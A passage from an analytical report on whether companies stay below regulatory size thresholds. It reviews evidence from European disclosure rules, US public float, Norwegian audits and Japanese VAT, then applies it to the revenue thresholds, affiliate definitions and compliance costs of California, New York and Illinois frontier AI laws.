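The 8% probably understates the response among companies that had something to gain from shrinking. A company usually became medium-sized only after exceeding two of three limits (on assets, sales and employees) for two years in a row. About two-thirds of the companies just above the asset limit still published no income statement, which suggests that only the other third had any reason to shrink. If only companies in that third shrank, about 24% of them did.

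Two changes over time support the explanation that companies were hiding information from rivals. When Britain raised its asset limit from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, the pile-up of companies moved from the old limit to the new one. And from 2007, a European directive required companies' accounts to be available electronically. The duty to publish stayed the same, but competitors in many countries no longer had to visit a local registry to read the accounts. Bernard and colleagues found significant avoidance of income statements only from that year. More profitable and faster-growing companies, which have more to hide from competitors, also avoided disclosure more often.

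The companies that shrank gave up about 6.5% of their assets on average. A company can reduce its assets by selling its customers' unpaid bills to a finance firm at a discount of 3% to 4% and using the cash to repay debt. Bernard and colleagues calculate that a reduction of this size would cost about 8% of a year's earnings. This is an illustration, because nobody observed which methods the companies used, and some may have found cheaper ones.

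Some companies may also have falsified their accounts. Bernard and colleagues think this was uncommon, because tax authorities examined the accounts and German managers could go to prison for up to three years for false reporting. But Spanish firms faced similar checks and still seem to have hidden sales. If the German companies still had some of the assets missing from their accounts, they gave up less to avoid disclosure than the 8% figure suggests, though they still risked punishment.

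Listed American companies can avoid some disclosure by keeping their public float low. Public float is the market value of the shares held by outside investors. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) collected public float figures from companies' annual reports for 1994 to 2018 and studied three thresholds.

| Public float | Period with the rule | What companies below the line avoided |
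|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure about finances, business and executive pay |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | An outside auditor's report on internal controls, and earlier filing deadlines |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | For recently listed companies: fuller disclosure, the report on internal controls and prompt use of new accounting rules |

Companies clustered just below all three thresholds while the rules were in force. They didn't cluster there in the comparison years without the rules, or at three other values where no rule began. To stay below a threshold, they mostly paid out more to shareholders and borrowed to replace the money, without cutting investment. The float is measured at the end of the second fiscal quarter, and the companies were also more likely to release bad news in that quarter, but not in the third. Bad news lowers the share price and therefore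 the float.

As Alvero and colleagues did for banks, Ewens and colleagues inferred the rules' cost from the largest company still willing to stay below the line, in this case by taking on extra debt. If z is the float a company would have without the rule and e is the float it chooses, the cost of the distortion is

Φ = ½ β η q z r² (1 − e/z)².

Here r is the interest rate on debt, η is the ratio of float to the book value of assets, and q is the company's market value relative to its book value. The term β describes how quickly debt becomes more costly as a company borrows more. Ewens and colleagues took its value, 4.733, from earlier research.

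The squared term makes small reductions very cheap. For a hypothetical company with η = 1, q = 1.5 and an interest rate of 8%, cutting the float from $80 million to $75 million costs about $7,000, while cutting it from $100 million to $75 million costs about $142,000.

By this method, the rules cost a median listed company 4.1% of its market value in total. Columbia Business School's summary of the research gives slightly different figures, 4.3% for a median company and 1.2% to 1.8% for companies near each threshold. As with the banks, the figures for companies near the thresholds are more reliable, because Ewens and colleagues used surveys and audit fees to extrapolate to other companies. All the figures depend on the borrowed value of β.

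The American pile-ups are weaker evidence than the European ones that companies dislike disclosure itself, because the American rules also brought auditors' fees and extra paperwork. But they show that firms respond readily when they can adjust the measured quantity without changing their business. A recently listed company could also lose its lighter duties by reaching $1 billion in gross revenue, a measure much like the one in the AI laws. Ewens and colleagues didn't study that threshold because they considered gross revenue much harder to manipulate than float. Michael Ewens also doubts that companies hold their float down indefinitely, since doing so takes effort and they want to grow.

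### No pile-up in Norway

Norway began letting small private companies drop their auditor in 2011. A company qualified if its previous year's results were within the limits of 5 million kroner in revenue, 20 million kroner in assets and 10 employees. In *Adults in the room?*, Lyngstadås and Mauritzen (2023) followed 2,866 companies until 2015 to study how losing an auditor affects dividends. They found that companies near the revenue limit paid out 35,000 to 85,000 kroner more without an auditor. Companies deliberately moving below the limit could have biased that comparison, so Lyngstadås and Mauritzen plotted revenue before and after the change and saw no pile-up below 5 million kroner.

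The cost of an audit doesn't obviously explain this. Dropping the auditor saved roughly 14,000 to 20,000 kroner a year, or 6% to 8% of the average sampled company's operating income. Bernard and colleagues cite an estimate that audits cost small and medium-sized British companies about 6% of after-tax earnings, yet British companies did pile up just below the threshold.

Having three limits doesn't explain it either. Exceeding any one of them ended the exemption, but revenue nearly always determined whether a company qualified. No more than four companies in any year from 2012 to 2015 were within the revenue limit but over the asset limit. In practice, Norway had a single revenue threshold based on the previous year, like the AI laws. Under the two-out-of-three test common elsewhere in Europe, by contrast, a company could focus on whichever measure was easiest to reduce.

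That measure was often assets, probably in large part because assets are easier to adjust. A company's assets are counted on the last day of its financial year, so the week before, it can sell some of its customers' unpaid bills and use the cash to repay a loan. Revenue builds up over twelve months, so reducing it means offering discounts, turning customers away or delaying sales, and delayed sales count towards the next year's total. Bernard and colleagues found strong pile-ups in British companies' assets but little sign of one in their sales, although many small companies didn't publish their sales, which would hide part of any effect. Lying was also difficult in Norway at first, because an auditor had checked the accounts that determined whether a company could drop its auditor.

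Many Norwegian companies didn't want the exemption. The sample sizes Lyngstadås and Mauritzen report imply that about six in ten companies within the limits kept their auditor. An audit can reassure lenders and owners, so some companies will pay for one voluntarily, just as some British companies voluntarily register for VAT. A company that would keep its auditor anyway has no reason to limit its revenue to qualify for the exemption.

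The test could also have missed a small response. Lyngstadås and Mauritzen judged the histograms by eye, and their data contain only about 140 yearly observations for each 100,000 kroner of revenue near the limit. If 4% of the companies just above the limit had moved below it, as Bernard and colleagues estimate for audits, about six observations would have shifted, but such a count typically varies by about 12 by chance. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a pile-up as large as the one at 49 declared employees in France, but not against one as small as Bernard and colleagues found.

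### Platforms that count their own users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, bases its main size threshold on user numbers, which, unlike revenue, leave no invoices or bank records for an auditor to check. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they create, pay for yearly independent audits and contribute to the cost of their own supervision. Each platform counts its own users and must publish the average at least every six months. The European Commission decides which platforms meet the threshold and can use information other than the published count.

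The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million users in February 2024. That August, it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The total depends heavily on which users Telegram counts, because the platform rules in the EU's Digital Services Act cover services that spread content to the public, such as open channels, but generally not private messages. Someone who uses Telegram only to write to friends may therefore not count.

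In August 2024 the Commission was checking whether Telegram's user figures were accurate, and by the end of that year it had not placed Telegram under the stricter rules. A count just below the threshold doesn't show that Telegram understated its users, since a service that really had 41 million would report the same number.

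## Splitting a company, and how AI laws count affiliates

A business can also get below a size threshold by splitting into several companies that are each below it, without selling less or misreporting anything. Some Japanese groups appear to have done this when the country introduced a value-added tax in 1989. The AI laws add together the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer could gain from splitting only if it gave up control of one of the parts.

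### Japanese groups that set up small companies

Japan's tax began in April 1989 at a rate of 3%. A firm normally owed the tax on its sales minus the tax it had paid on its purchases. A firm with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) two years earlier could use a simpler method, which in most industries assumed that purchases made up 80% of sales. It owed 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of its sales, regardless of its actual purchases.

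For many firms this was a subsidy. If s is total sales and v is the true share of sales left after purchases, the yearly saving is 0.03 × s × (v − 0.2). A firm with 500 million yen in sales and a v of 35% saved 2.25 million yen, or about $15,000. A firm with twice those sales saved nothing, but if it had split into two equal companies, they would have saved 4.5 million yen between them.

In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2009) found that companies clustered just below the line after the reform, and argued that large firms had an incentive to "masquerade" as many small ones. Onji's 2006 working paper of the same title compares 13,760 companies from fiscal 1988 with 15,901 from 1990, all of them either listed companies or members of a listed company's group. The share of companies with sales of about 500 million yen rose by 12.4% in relative terms.

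After Onji adjusted for changes in industry, age and other characteristics, companies with sales between about 560 million and 1,080 million yen had become less common. Splitting would produce a gap of roughly that width, because any company with less than 1 billion yen in sales can be split into two halves that both qualify. If firms had only held back sales, the missing companies would mostly have come from just above 500 million yen. The size of the effect depends on how much Onji smoothed the data, and it disappears with heavy smoothing. But the same comparison between 1998 and 2000, when no rule began at 500 million yen, showed no change at any level of smoothing.

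Onji then looked for signs of splitting among 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Subsidiaries founded in the first two years of the tax were 7.3 percentage points more likely to be below the threshold than those founded before firms expected the reform (standard error about 2.6 points). Onji estimated that tax explained 10.7% of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991, or 12.7% by a second method.

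The 10.7% figure assumes that without the tax, the ratio of small to large new subsidiaries would have stayed the same. Japan's economic boom was ending at about the time the effect faded, so some of the small subsidiaries may have been unrelated to the tax. Onji controlled for growth in each industry, and found the response among smaller parent companies, for which the saving mattered more. But the pile-up was no larger in industries where the saving was greater.

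One case in the data is hard to explain except as an attempt to stay below the threshold. S-Line, a trucking group, founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house. The new company had the same address, telephone number and legal representative as an existing subsidiary. Their combined sales that year were 529 million yen, so a single company would have exceeded the threshold by 29 million yen.

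A saving of $10,000 to $25,000 a year was enough to prompt a split. Groups often put their transport operations in a separate company, which probably disrupted the rest of the business very little. Splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990. This was only 3.4% of the total cost of the simpler method, because most of the benefit went to firms that would have been small without splitting.

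Japan had a rule against splitting companies, but it was easy to avoid. The tax authority counted a new company with its parent only if the parent had set it up by contributing assets and related parties closely held its shares. Even then, the authority taxed the new company separately in later years if the two were in different industries.

### How Britain puts a divided business back together

Britain has a broader rule. Under the *Value Added Tax Act 1994, Schedule 1* (1994), a business must register for VAT once its taxable sales over a year exceed £90,000. Suppose a couple runs a café through two companies, one selling £60,000 of food and the other £60,000 of drinks. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), can issue a direction treating them as one business with £120,000 in sales, which makes each company liable for the whole VAT bill.

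HMRC must show that both companies make taxable sales as part of one wider activity, and that these sales together are over the limit. Whether the separation is artificial depends on how closely "financial, economic and organisational links" bind the companies. According to HMRC's staff manual, *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, HMRC doesn't have to prove an intention to avoid tax, only that the separation resulted in avoidance.

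A direction takes effect on the date it is made or later, so the couple would keep whatever they had saved until then. If they later set up a third company to sell cakes, HMRC could add it to the direction from the day it started selling.

HMRC can also argue that there was only ever one business. ICAEW (2023), the accountants' professional body, calls this a failed separation. If HMRC succeeds, the tax is due from the date when combined sales first passed the limit. This is harder to establish because HMRC has to prove it to a tribunal as a matter of fact, and HMRC acknowledges that it has lost such cases because it lacked the information to rebut even weak arguments.

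The British test doesn't require the two businesses to have the same owner, but an official has to notice the split and gather evidence. The AI laws combine companies automatically, but only if they are linked by control.

### One owner, two companies

All three state AI laws define an affiliate in the same words, as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly". The definition appears in SB 53 (reproduced by Counsel Stack), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

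Suppose one person owns a research company and a sales company. The research company has $50 million in revenue and has trained a model above the computing threshold, which makes it a frontier developer. The sales company has $600 million in revenue and has never trained a model. Because the two companies are under common control, their revenues are added together. The total of $650 million makes the research company a large frontier developer, although its own revenue is only a tenth of the $500 million threshold.

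| What the owner does | Revenue counted for the research company |
|---|---|
| Holds both companies directly | $650 million |
| Puts a holding company above each of them | $650 million |
| Divides the sales company into two | $650 million |
| Keeps 40% of the sales company and sells the rest | $50 million or $650 million, depending on what "control" means |
| Sells all of the sales company to an unrelated buyer | $50 million, though perhaps not until the next year |

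Splitting could even push a group over the threshold. If the research company's $50 million is what the sales company pays it for the model, the group has received only $600 million from outside customers. The laws refer to revenue that the companies "collectively had", but don't specify whether internal payments count. A group with $470 million in outside sales and $50 million in internal payments would be over the threshold only if they do.

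The split may also make it unclear which company must provide the report that accompanies each new model. A frontier developer must provide it when deploying the model, which means making the model available to a third party. If the sales company counts as a third party, the research company deploys the model by handing it over and must provide the report. If not, the sales company deploys the model to customers, but it isn't a frontier developer, so neither company would have to provide the report. A regulator would probably reject that interpretation. New York and Illinois define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which might let the regulator treat the two companies as one developer.

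### Where control is open to dispute

None of the three sets of definitions explains what control means. It could mean holding more than half the votes, or having the practical power to direct a company's decisions. The two can differ, as in the S-Line case, where the group's owner was the legal representative of all 41 subsidiaries but the group held less than half of the voting shares in the new company.

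The definition of control matters most when a rich company holds a minority stake in a laboratory. For example, a cloud provider with $100 billion in revenue might own 30% of a laboratory, appoint a director, have a veto over its budget and supply all its computers. If control requires a majority of votes, the laboratory counts only its own revenue. If practical power is enough, the provider's revenue could make the laboratory count as large before it has sold anything. The controller can also be an individual, so if a founder controls both a start-up and a retail chain, the chain's sales count towards the start-up's total.

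Two parents may each own half of a joint venture, so that either can block a decision but neither can make one alone. If each parent has $400 million in revenue and the venture has none of its own, the venture's total including affiliates is $800 million if both parents control it, $400 million if only one does, and zero if neither does. The New York and Illinois definitions include joint ventures as persons, so the venture itself can be a frontier developer, but they don't determine whose revenue it must add.

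An exclusive licence can separate research from sales without any shared ownership. A laboratory might license its model to an independent distributor that earns $600 million a year selling it and pays the laboratory $50 million of that in royalties. Only the royalties are the laboratory's revenue, unless the contract gives one company control of the other. Being the only seller probably wouldn't give the distributor control of the laboratory, but a right to approve the laboratory's budget and decide which models it trains might.

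Selling the model itself raises a different problem, because the laws place the duties on whoever trained it. A buyer that has never trained or begun training a frontier model isn't a frontier developer, even if it has billions in revenue, at least until it does further training of its own. The seller remains a frontier developer in California and New York. If the sale price counts as gross revenue, a $600 million sale would make the seller a large developer the following year, when it no longer has the model. New York and Illinois require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, so the legislators expected such sales, but they gave the buyer no matching duty.

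If the buyer takes over the whole laboratory, the two become affiliates. The laws don't specify whether the buyer's revenue from the previous calendar year counts at once or only after the companies have been affiliated for a year. The same gap affects an owner that sells its sales company in December and wants the research company to count as small in January.

A large customer's revenue doesn't count toward the developer's total. A bank with $20 billion in revenue can build its services on a model from a laboratory with $50 million, and millions of people may then use a model whose developer has no duty to publish a safety framework. If the bank commissions the model, chooses the data and supplies the computers, it might itself be a large frontier developer, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training".

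These arrangements cost far more than the Japanese splits did. S-Line ran both of its companies after the split, whereas an AI developer has to give up control of the other company to stop that company's revenue from counting. An owner that sells the sales company in the example is paid for it, but can no longer set its prices or stop it from switching to a rival's model. At a 20% margin, the sales company earns $120 million a year. If the separation reduced that profit by 2%, the loss would be $2.4 million a year, more than the $2 million that earlier examples assumed the duties cost each year.

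Few developers are therefore likely to separate from a business they own just to stay below the threshold. A laboratory seems more likely to take money from a cloud provider, or sign an exclusive distribution deal, for ordinary commercial reasons, and then have less revenue that counts toward the threshold than the business around its model would suggest.

### Ownership filings come only from companies above the line

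Regulators need to know who owns a company to identify its affiliates. New York's list of people who own at least 5% of a private developer could help, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text requires the same list. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only holders of at least 50%, so it will often be empty.

Only large frontier developers file these lists. A research company that claims $50 million in revenue and no affiliates files nothing, so the state doesn't learn from it that its owner also owns a $600 million sales company. The sales company files nothing either, because it has never trained a model. The lists therefore show only who owns companies that have already accepted the heavier duties, and another affiliate would change little for those companies.

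The filings could still expose a hidden affiliate later. If the research company first registers in 2030, its list must include anyone who held 5% since 2025, and the state could ask why the company had not counted that owner's other businesses before. A filing might also name someone who owns a second, smaller frontier developer. But filings list only shareholders, so they wouldn't show a distributor or cloud provider whose power over the company comes entirely from a contract.

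New York could close part of this gap without a new law. Its office can adopt rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. These powers might let it define control or ask smaller frontier developers who owns them, though a developer could argue that asking about ownership goes beyond the act.

### The clause in California's vetoed bill

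An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had structured themselves "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure obstructed a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

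This clause determined who would pay, not how to measure a developer's size. SB 1047 had no revenue test to avoid. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Moving such a model to a subsidiary would not have exempted it.

The clause mattered because the penalties were large. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, they could reach 10% of the model's computing cost the first time and 30% after that, in addition to damages. If the computing cost $200 million, that is $20 million and then $60 million. A research company with $50 million in revenue might be unable to pay, and the clause would have let a court collect from the sales company. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the research company could probably pay itself.

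New York's act and the engrossed Illinois text have no comparable clause, and neither do the SB 53 definitions that determine which developers are large. Courts can still use general company law. The law firm Epps & Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* says that a creditor in California has to show control, misuse of the company's separate status and an unfair result. Close coordination between companies isn't enough. To reach a sister company, the creditor must first establish the owner's liability and then extend it to the sister company. SB 1047 would have let a court hold the affiliates liable directly.

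## Whether an AI developer would hold its revenue below $500 million

Without splitting up its business, an AI developer can stay below the threshold by selling less or by moving revenue from one year into the next. Two commentaries on California's law raise the possibility that developers will do this. *More on SB 53*, an essay published in the newsletter Out of Control in 2025 while legislators were still debating the bill, objects that thresholds "introduce cliff effects that distort firm growth" and gives France's 50-employee line as the example. The essay adds that thresholds can reduce the number of challengers that grow large enough to compete with the biggest firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that unnamed observers fear a "regulatory cliff", with companies arranging their operations to stay below $500 million.

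Neither commentary gives an example of an AI company holding its revenue below $500 million. The French precedent is also weaker than the essay assumes, because payroll records show little sign that French firms avoided hiring a fiftieth worker. Developers still have an incentive to stay below the threshold, and its strength depends on what the duties cost, what a developer earns on the sales that would take it past $500 million, and how fast it is growing.

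### What the duties might cost

There seems to be no published estimate of the total cost of the large-developer duties in the three states. Each available figure covers either one duty or a related law.

The audit is probably the largest expense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives prices from $300,000–600,000, through $1 million or more, to several million dollars a year. The price rises with the level of assurance, meaning how deeply the auditor looks and how confident the conclusion can be. The Illinois audit may be near the bottom of that range. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the safeguards are good enough. But the law firm Cooley expects it to be harder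 than a financial or privacy audit, since the developer must still justify its judgments about catastrophic risk and show that its controls work.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI models to read an earlier version of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours its paperwork would take a developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart's earlier essay, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, lists hourly rates of about $101 for an in-house lawyer and $395 for a contract software engineer. At those rates, the first year's paperwork would cost between $108,000 and $1.1 million.

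Chatbot guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart describes similar estimates as "heroic". Official forecasts aren't much more reliable. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced models, it expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total for as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three industry groups called that far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, guessed that each developer would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $395 an hour, that would buy about 1,400 to 2,100 hours, which is within the range of the chatbots' estimates for New York.

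Writing California's quarterly summaries is a similar task. A summary should take little work when nothing has changed, though Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* complains that large developers must file one even then.

Testing is the other large cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million: €644,000 for five extra staff for just over five months, €410,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. That was 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion it expected such a model to cost, most of it for chips. Training on that scale has probably become much cheaper since 2023, so the share would be higher now. The Future Society wanted stricter rules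 and Rinehart opposed New York's bill, but both sets of estimates come to no more than a couple of million dollars.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers for supervision, but nobody outside the two states' offices knows yet how much. As a loose comparison, Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*, reports that the European Commission charged the largest online platforms €58.2 million in total. That averages €2.3 million for each of the 25 platforms then on its list, and several of them went to court over the fees. A state office that supervises a handful of AI developers will probably cost much less to run.

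The table totals these items for one developer that releases one large model a year. The fees are entirely assumed. The high figure assumes that each of the two offices costs $10 million a year and that eight developers split the cost equally.

| Duty | Low ($ million a year) | High ($ million a year) | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 0.3 | 4.0 | Brundage and colleagues, taking "several million" as 4 |
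| Writing and reporting | 0.03 | 1.1 | Rinehart's range of hours, at $101 and $395 an hour |
| Extra testing | 0 | 1.6 | The Future Society; zero if the developer already does it |
| State fees | 0.2 | 2.5 | Assumed |
| Total | 0.5 | 9.2 | |

An assumed cost of $10 million a year is therefore slightly above the top of the range, which favours the critics.

### Who would gain by stopping

Suppose the duties cost $10 million a year and the developer keeps 50 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Dividing the cost by the margin, as for any notch, gives a range of $20 million, so only developers whose revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $520 million gain by stopping at the threshold. A developer that would otherwise have $900 million in revenue would have to turn away $400 million in sales, giving up $200 million in margin to save $10 million.

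The 50% margin is also an assumption. Every customer uses computing power that the developer has to own or rent, and a developer short of chips may earn little on its last sales. The range extends to $550 million at a 20% margin and to $600 million at 10%.

Few fast-growing companies ever have a year in that range. A developer whose revenue triples every year might earn $60 million, $180 million and then $540 million, which takes it past the range. If it had started at $57 million, its third year would have brought in $513 million, and stopping would have paid. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly totals are always ln 3 apart, and the range from $500 million to $520 million is ln 1.04 wide. If the totals are equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, the chance that one of them lands in the range is

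ln(520/500) / ln 3 = 0.039 / 1.099 ≈ 3.6%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other costs and growth rates, still with a 50% margin. The last three columns give the chance that a developer has at least one year in which stopping would pay.

| Yearly cost of the duties | Revenue at which stopping pays | Growth of 20% a year | Revenue triples | Revenue grows twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
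| $2 million | $500–504 million | 4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| $10 million | $500–520 million | 22% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| $50 million | $500–600 million | 100% | 17% | 7% |
| $100 million | $500–700 million | 100% | 31% | 14% |

A cost of $100 million would be a fifth of a developer's revenue at the $500 million threshold and more than ten times the high estimate above. Even at that cost, about two-thirds of the developers that triple their revenue each year would go from below the range to above it in a single year.

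These chances are probably too high for fast-growing companies, because a customer turned away this year usually doesn't come back the next. Suppose a developer is on course for revenue of $520 million this year and $1.56 billion the next. If it permanently turns away 4% of its business to stay below $500 million this year, it loses about $20 million in sales in the first year and $60 million in the second. It would give up $40 million in margin to avoid one year of duties worth $10 million. When the second year's losses are included, staying below $500 million is worthwhile only for developers on course for $505 million or less, and the chance of being one of them falls to about 0.9%.

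### Moving sales into January

Delaying revenue costs much less than refusing it. A developer on course for $510 million in revenue in 2027 needs to delay only $10 million of it past December 31. If its revenue is tripling each year at a steady rate, December alone brings in about $67 million, so the delay would cover roughly 15% of that month's revenue. At the one cent per dollar assumed earlier for shifting an invoice, this costs $100,000 and saves the $10 million that the duties would cost in 2028.

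Accounting rules limit how much revenue a developer can move from one year to the next. A company normally counts a subscription as revenue month by month, as it provides the service. If it signs a $12 million one-year contract on January 1 instead of December 1, it moves only $1 million out of the old year. Fees for using a model usually count when the customer uses it, so a developer could delay them only by restricting customers' usage in December, or by giving usage away then and charging more later. Customers might not accept the higher price.

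If a developer could move a quarter of December's revenue, delay alone would work for companies on course for up to about $517 million. By moving that quarter and also turning away sales, it could justify staying below from as high as about $538 million, and the chance of having a year in the range would rise to 6.6%. (This again ignores the later loss of the customers turned away.)

Moving revenue into the next year would keep the developer below $500 million only once. After moving $10 million from 2027 into 2028, it would earn about $1.54 billion in 2028. To stay below $500 million again, it would have to move more than $1 billion out of 2028, but December would bring in only about $200 million.

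Even with slow growth, staying below the line would be harder in the second year, because the delayed sales would count toward that year's revenue. At 5% growth, the same developer would have about $545 million in revenue in 2028, including the $10 million delayed from the year before. It would have to delay nearly all of December's revenue to stay below the line again.

### A free delay for companies that leap past the line

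Fast-growing developers also get a delay without doing anything, because all three laws look at the preceding year's revenue.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. It has only the lighter duties throughout 2028. If its revenue grows steadily, its 2028 total passes $500 million around the second week of September. The heavier duties begin almost four months later, on January 1, 2029, and the Illinois audit requirement begins 90 days after that.

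Anthropic, a much larger company, has grown on that scale. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). In the latter quarter, it took in an average of $500 million in less than three days. If a company's trailing twelve-month revenue grew twelvefold a year, it would go from $500 million to $520 million in about six days.

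The tripling assumed above isn't extreme for this industry. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 47% in the latest quarter, but even that rate would more than quadruple its revenue in a year. Anthropic's revenue was already far above $500 million in 2025, though, so its growth doesn't show what a developer with $480 million would do, and the company may also be exceptional.

### Which developers are near the line

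No published calendar-year revenue figure seems to place a frontier developer within a few percent of $500 million. No developer appears to have said it is holding revenue down because of these laws, and nobody seems to have reported behaviour that suggests one is doing so.

It isn't clear which companies are frontier developers, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use and outsiders have to estimate it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Brookings says the law covers about five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it also says no model had yet passed the computing threshold, which contradicts LawAI. Regardless, all the companies Brookings names had revenue far above $500 million.

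That leaves xAI as the only frontier developer that anyone has publicly placed below $500 million, and the placement is doubtful. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, also runs the rocket company SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in revenue. If he controls both companies in the sense the law intends, SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total, and xAI was above the threshold all along. If not, xAI may simply have had less than $500 million in revenue. LawAI doesn't suggest that xAI turned business away.

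The French developer Mistral AI might also come close to $500 million in revenue at some point. Its announcement *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reports that it has raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The announcement mentions more than 125 large corporate customers but doesn't disclose Mistral's revenue or whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. Mistral plans to spend the money on computing for training and on faster commercial growth. A funding announcement is marketing, but a company that meant to keep its revenue below $500 million would be unlikely to promise its investors such growth.

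The lack of examples is weak evidence that developers won't respond, because they have had little time. California's legislators settled on the $500 million figure in September 2025, less than four months before the end of the first year whose revenue counted. New York's duties begin in January 2027 and depend on revenue in 2026. The Illinois framework and audit duties begin in 2028, so 2027 is the first year whose revenue counts for them. Before the last weeks of 2026, a developer with revenue near $500 million therefore had little reason to delay sales, and the Illinois audit gives it no reason until late 2027. Its accounts for the last weeks of 2026 may never become public.

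### Investors and customers

A developer's owners usually care more about its future size than about this year's profit, so holding revenue below the threshold would cost them more than the profit on the lost sales. Mistral, for example, is valued at €21 billion. If slower growth led investors to value such a company just 0.1% lower, its owners would lose €21 million, about twice the yearly cost of the duties under the $10 million assumption. If investors value a developer at 20 times its yearly revenue, turning away $10 million in sales would lower its value by $200 million, unless it could persuade them that the sales would come back. The developer could explain a decision to delay an invoice until January much more easily to investors than a decision to turn away sales.

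Investors and customers may also want the documents that the law requires. Brookings expects safety reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, which would lead start-ups to adopt them voluntarily. Some venture capital investors worry that such expectations will raise their companies' costs, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, now runs an institute that promotes independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes how insurers and investors could push AI companies into audits that no law requires. These are predictions, and Brundage's institute is working to make the one about audits come true.

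If they are right, the incentive to stay small shrinks, because a developer saves only the costs that the law adds. Suppose customers already insist on a framework and an audit that account for $6 million of the $10 million. The law then adds $4 million, and a developer gains by staying below $500 million only if its revenue would otherwise be less than $508 million. Many British companies below the VAT threshold register voluntarily for a similar reason.

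Holding revenue below $500 million would not exempt a developer from the EU's stricter duties for general-purpose models, which don't depend on revenue. The duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A developer that earns $50 million and sells a frontier model in Europe must still assess and document the model's risks.

### Exposure to regulators and lawsuits

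Some developers may fear an audit's findings more than its cost. Cooley warns that an audit report could show regulators where a developer's governance is weak, and that its findings could become evidence in lawsuits. *More on SB 53* raises a similar objection to the anonymous reporting channel that only large developers must run. The board receives a quarterly summary of employees' reports, which a plaintiff could later use to argue that the directors knew of a danger and did nothing. LawAI considers these summaries a strength of the law because directors learn from them what worries employees.

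(The essay also objects that employees could use the law's whistleblower protections to block their own dismissal, but a developer can't escape most of those protections by staying small.)

Nobody has estimated what this exposure would cost AI developers. The closest comparison is with the European companies that shrank to keep their income statements private, which Bernard and colleagues estimate cost them about 8% of a year's earnings. An AI developer with $500 million in revenue and $100 million in earnings that valued privacy as highly would give up $8 million for it. Adding that to the $10 million would extend the range to $536 million and, if revenue triples each year, raise the chance of landing in it to about 6%. The comparison is loose because many AI developers have no earnings. Also, the European companies would have had to show rivals how profitable they were if they hadn't shrunk,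 whereas an AI developer can redact the public copy of its audit report.

Fines change the calculation only slightly. Ten fines at California's maximum of $1 million each would double the assumed cost for that year and extend the range to $540 million. A lawsuit after a disaster could cost far more than any fine, but victims can also sue developers below the threshold.

A developer on course for $900 million in revenue would gain financially from staying below $500 million only if all these costs together exceeded $200 million a year. That is hard to imagine unless the developer is hiding something that an auditor would find. Its motive would then resemble that of the Spanish firms that kept their revenue low to protect their tax evasion, and it would be the developer that regulators most wanted to examine.

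### Slow growth and one-off deals

Avoidance is most plausible for a slow-growing developer. If its revenue grows 5% a year, with the same $10 million cost and 50% margin, it has about an 80% chance of having a year in the range. It also loses less by waiting, because the customers it turns away would not have tripled their spending by the next year.

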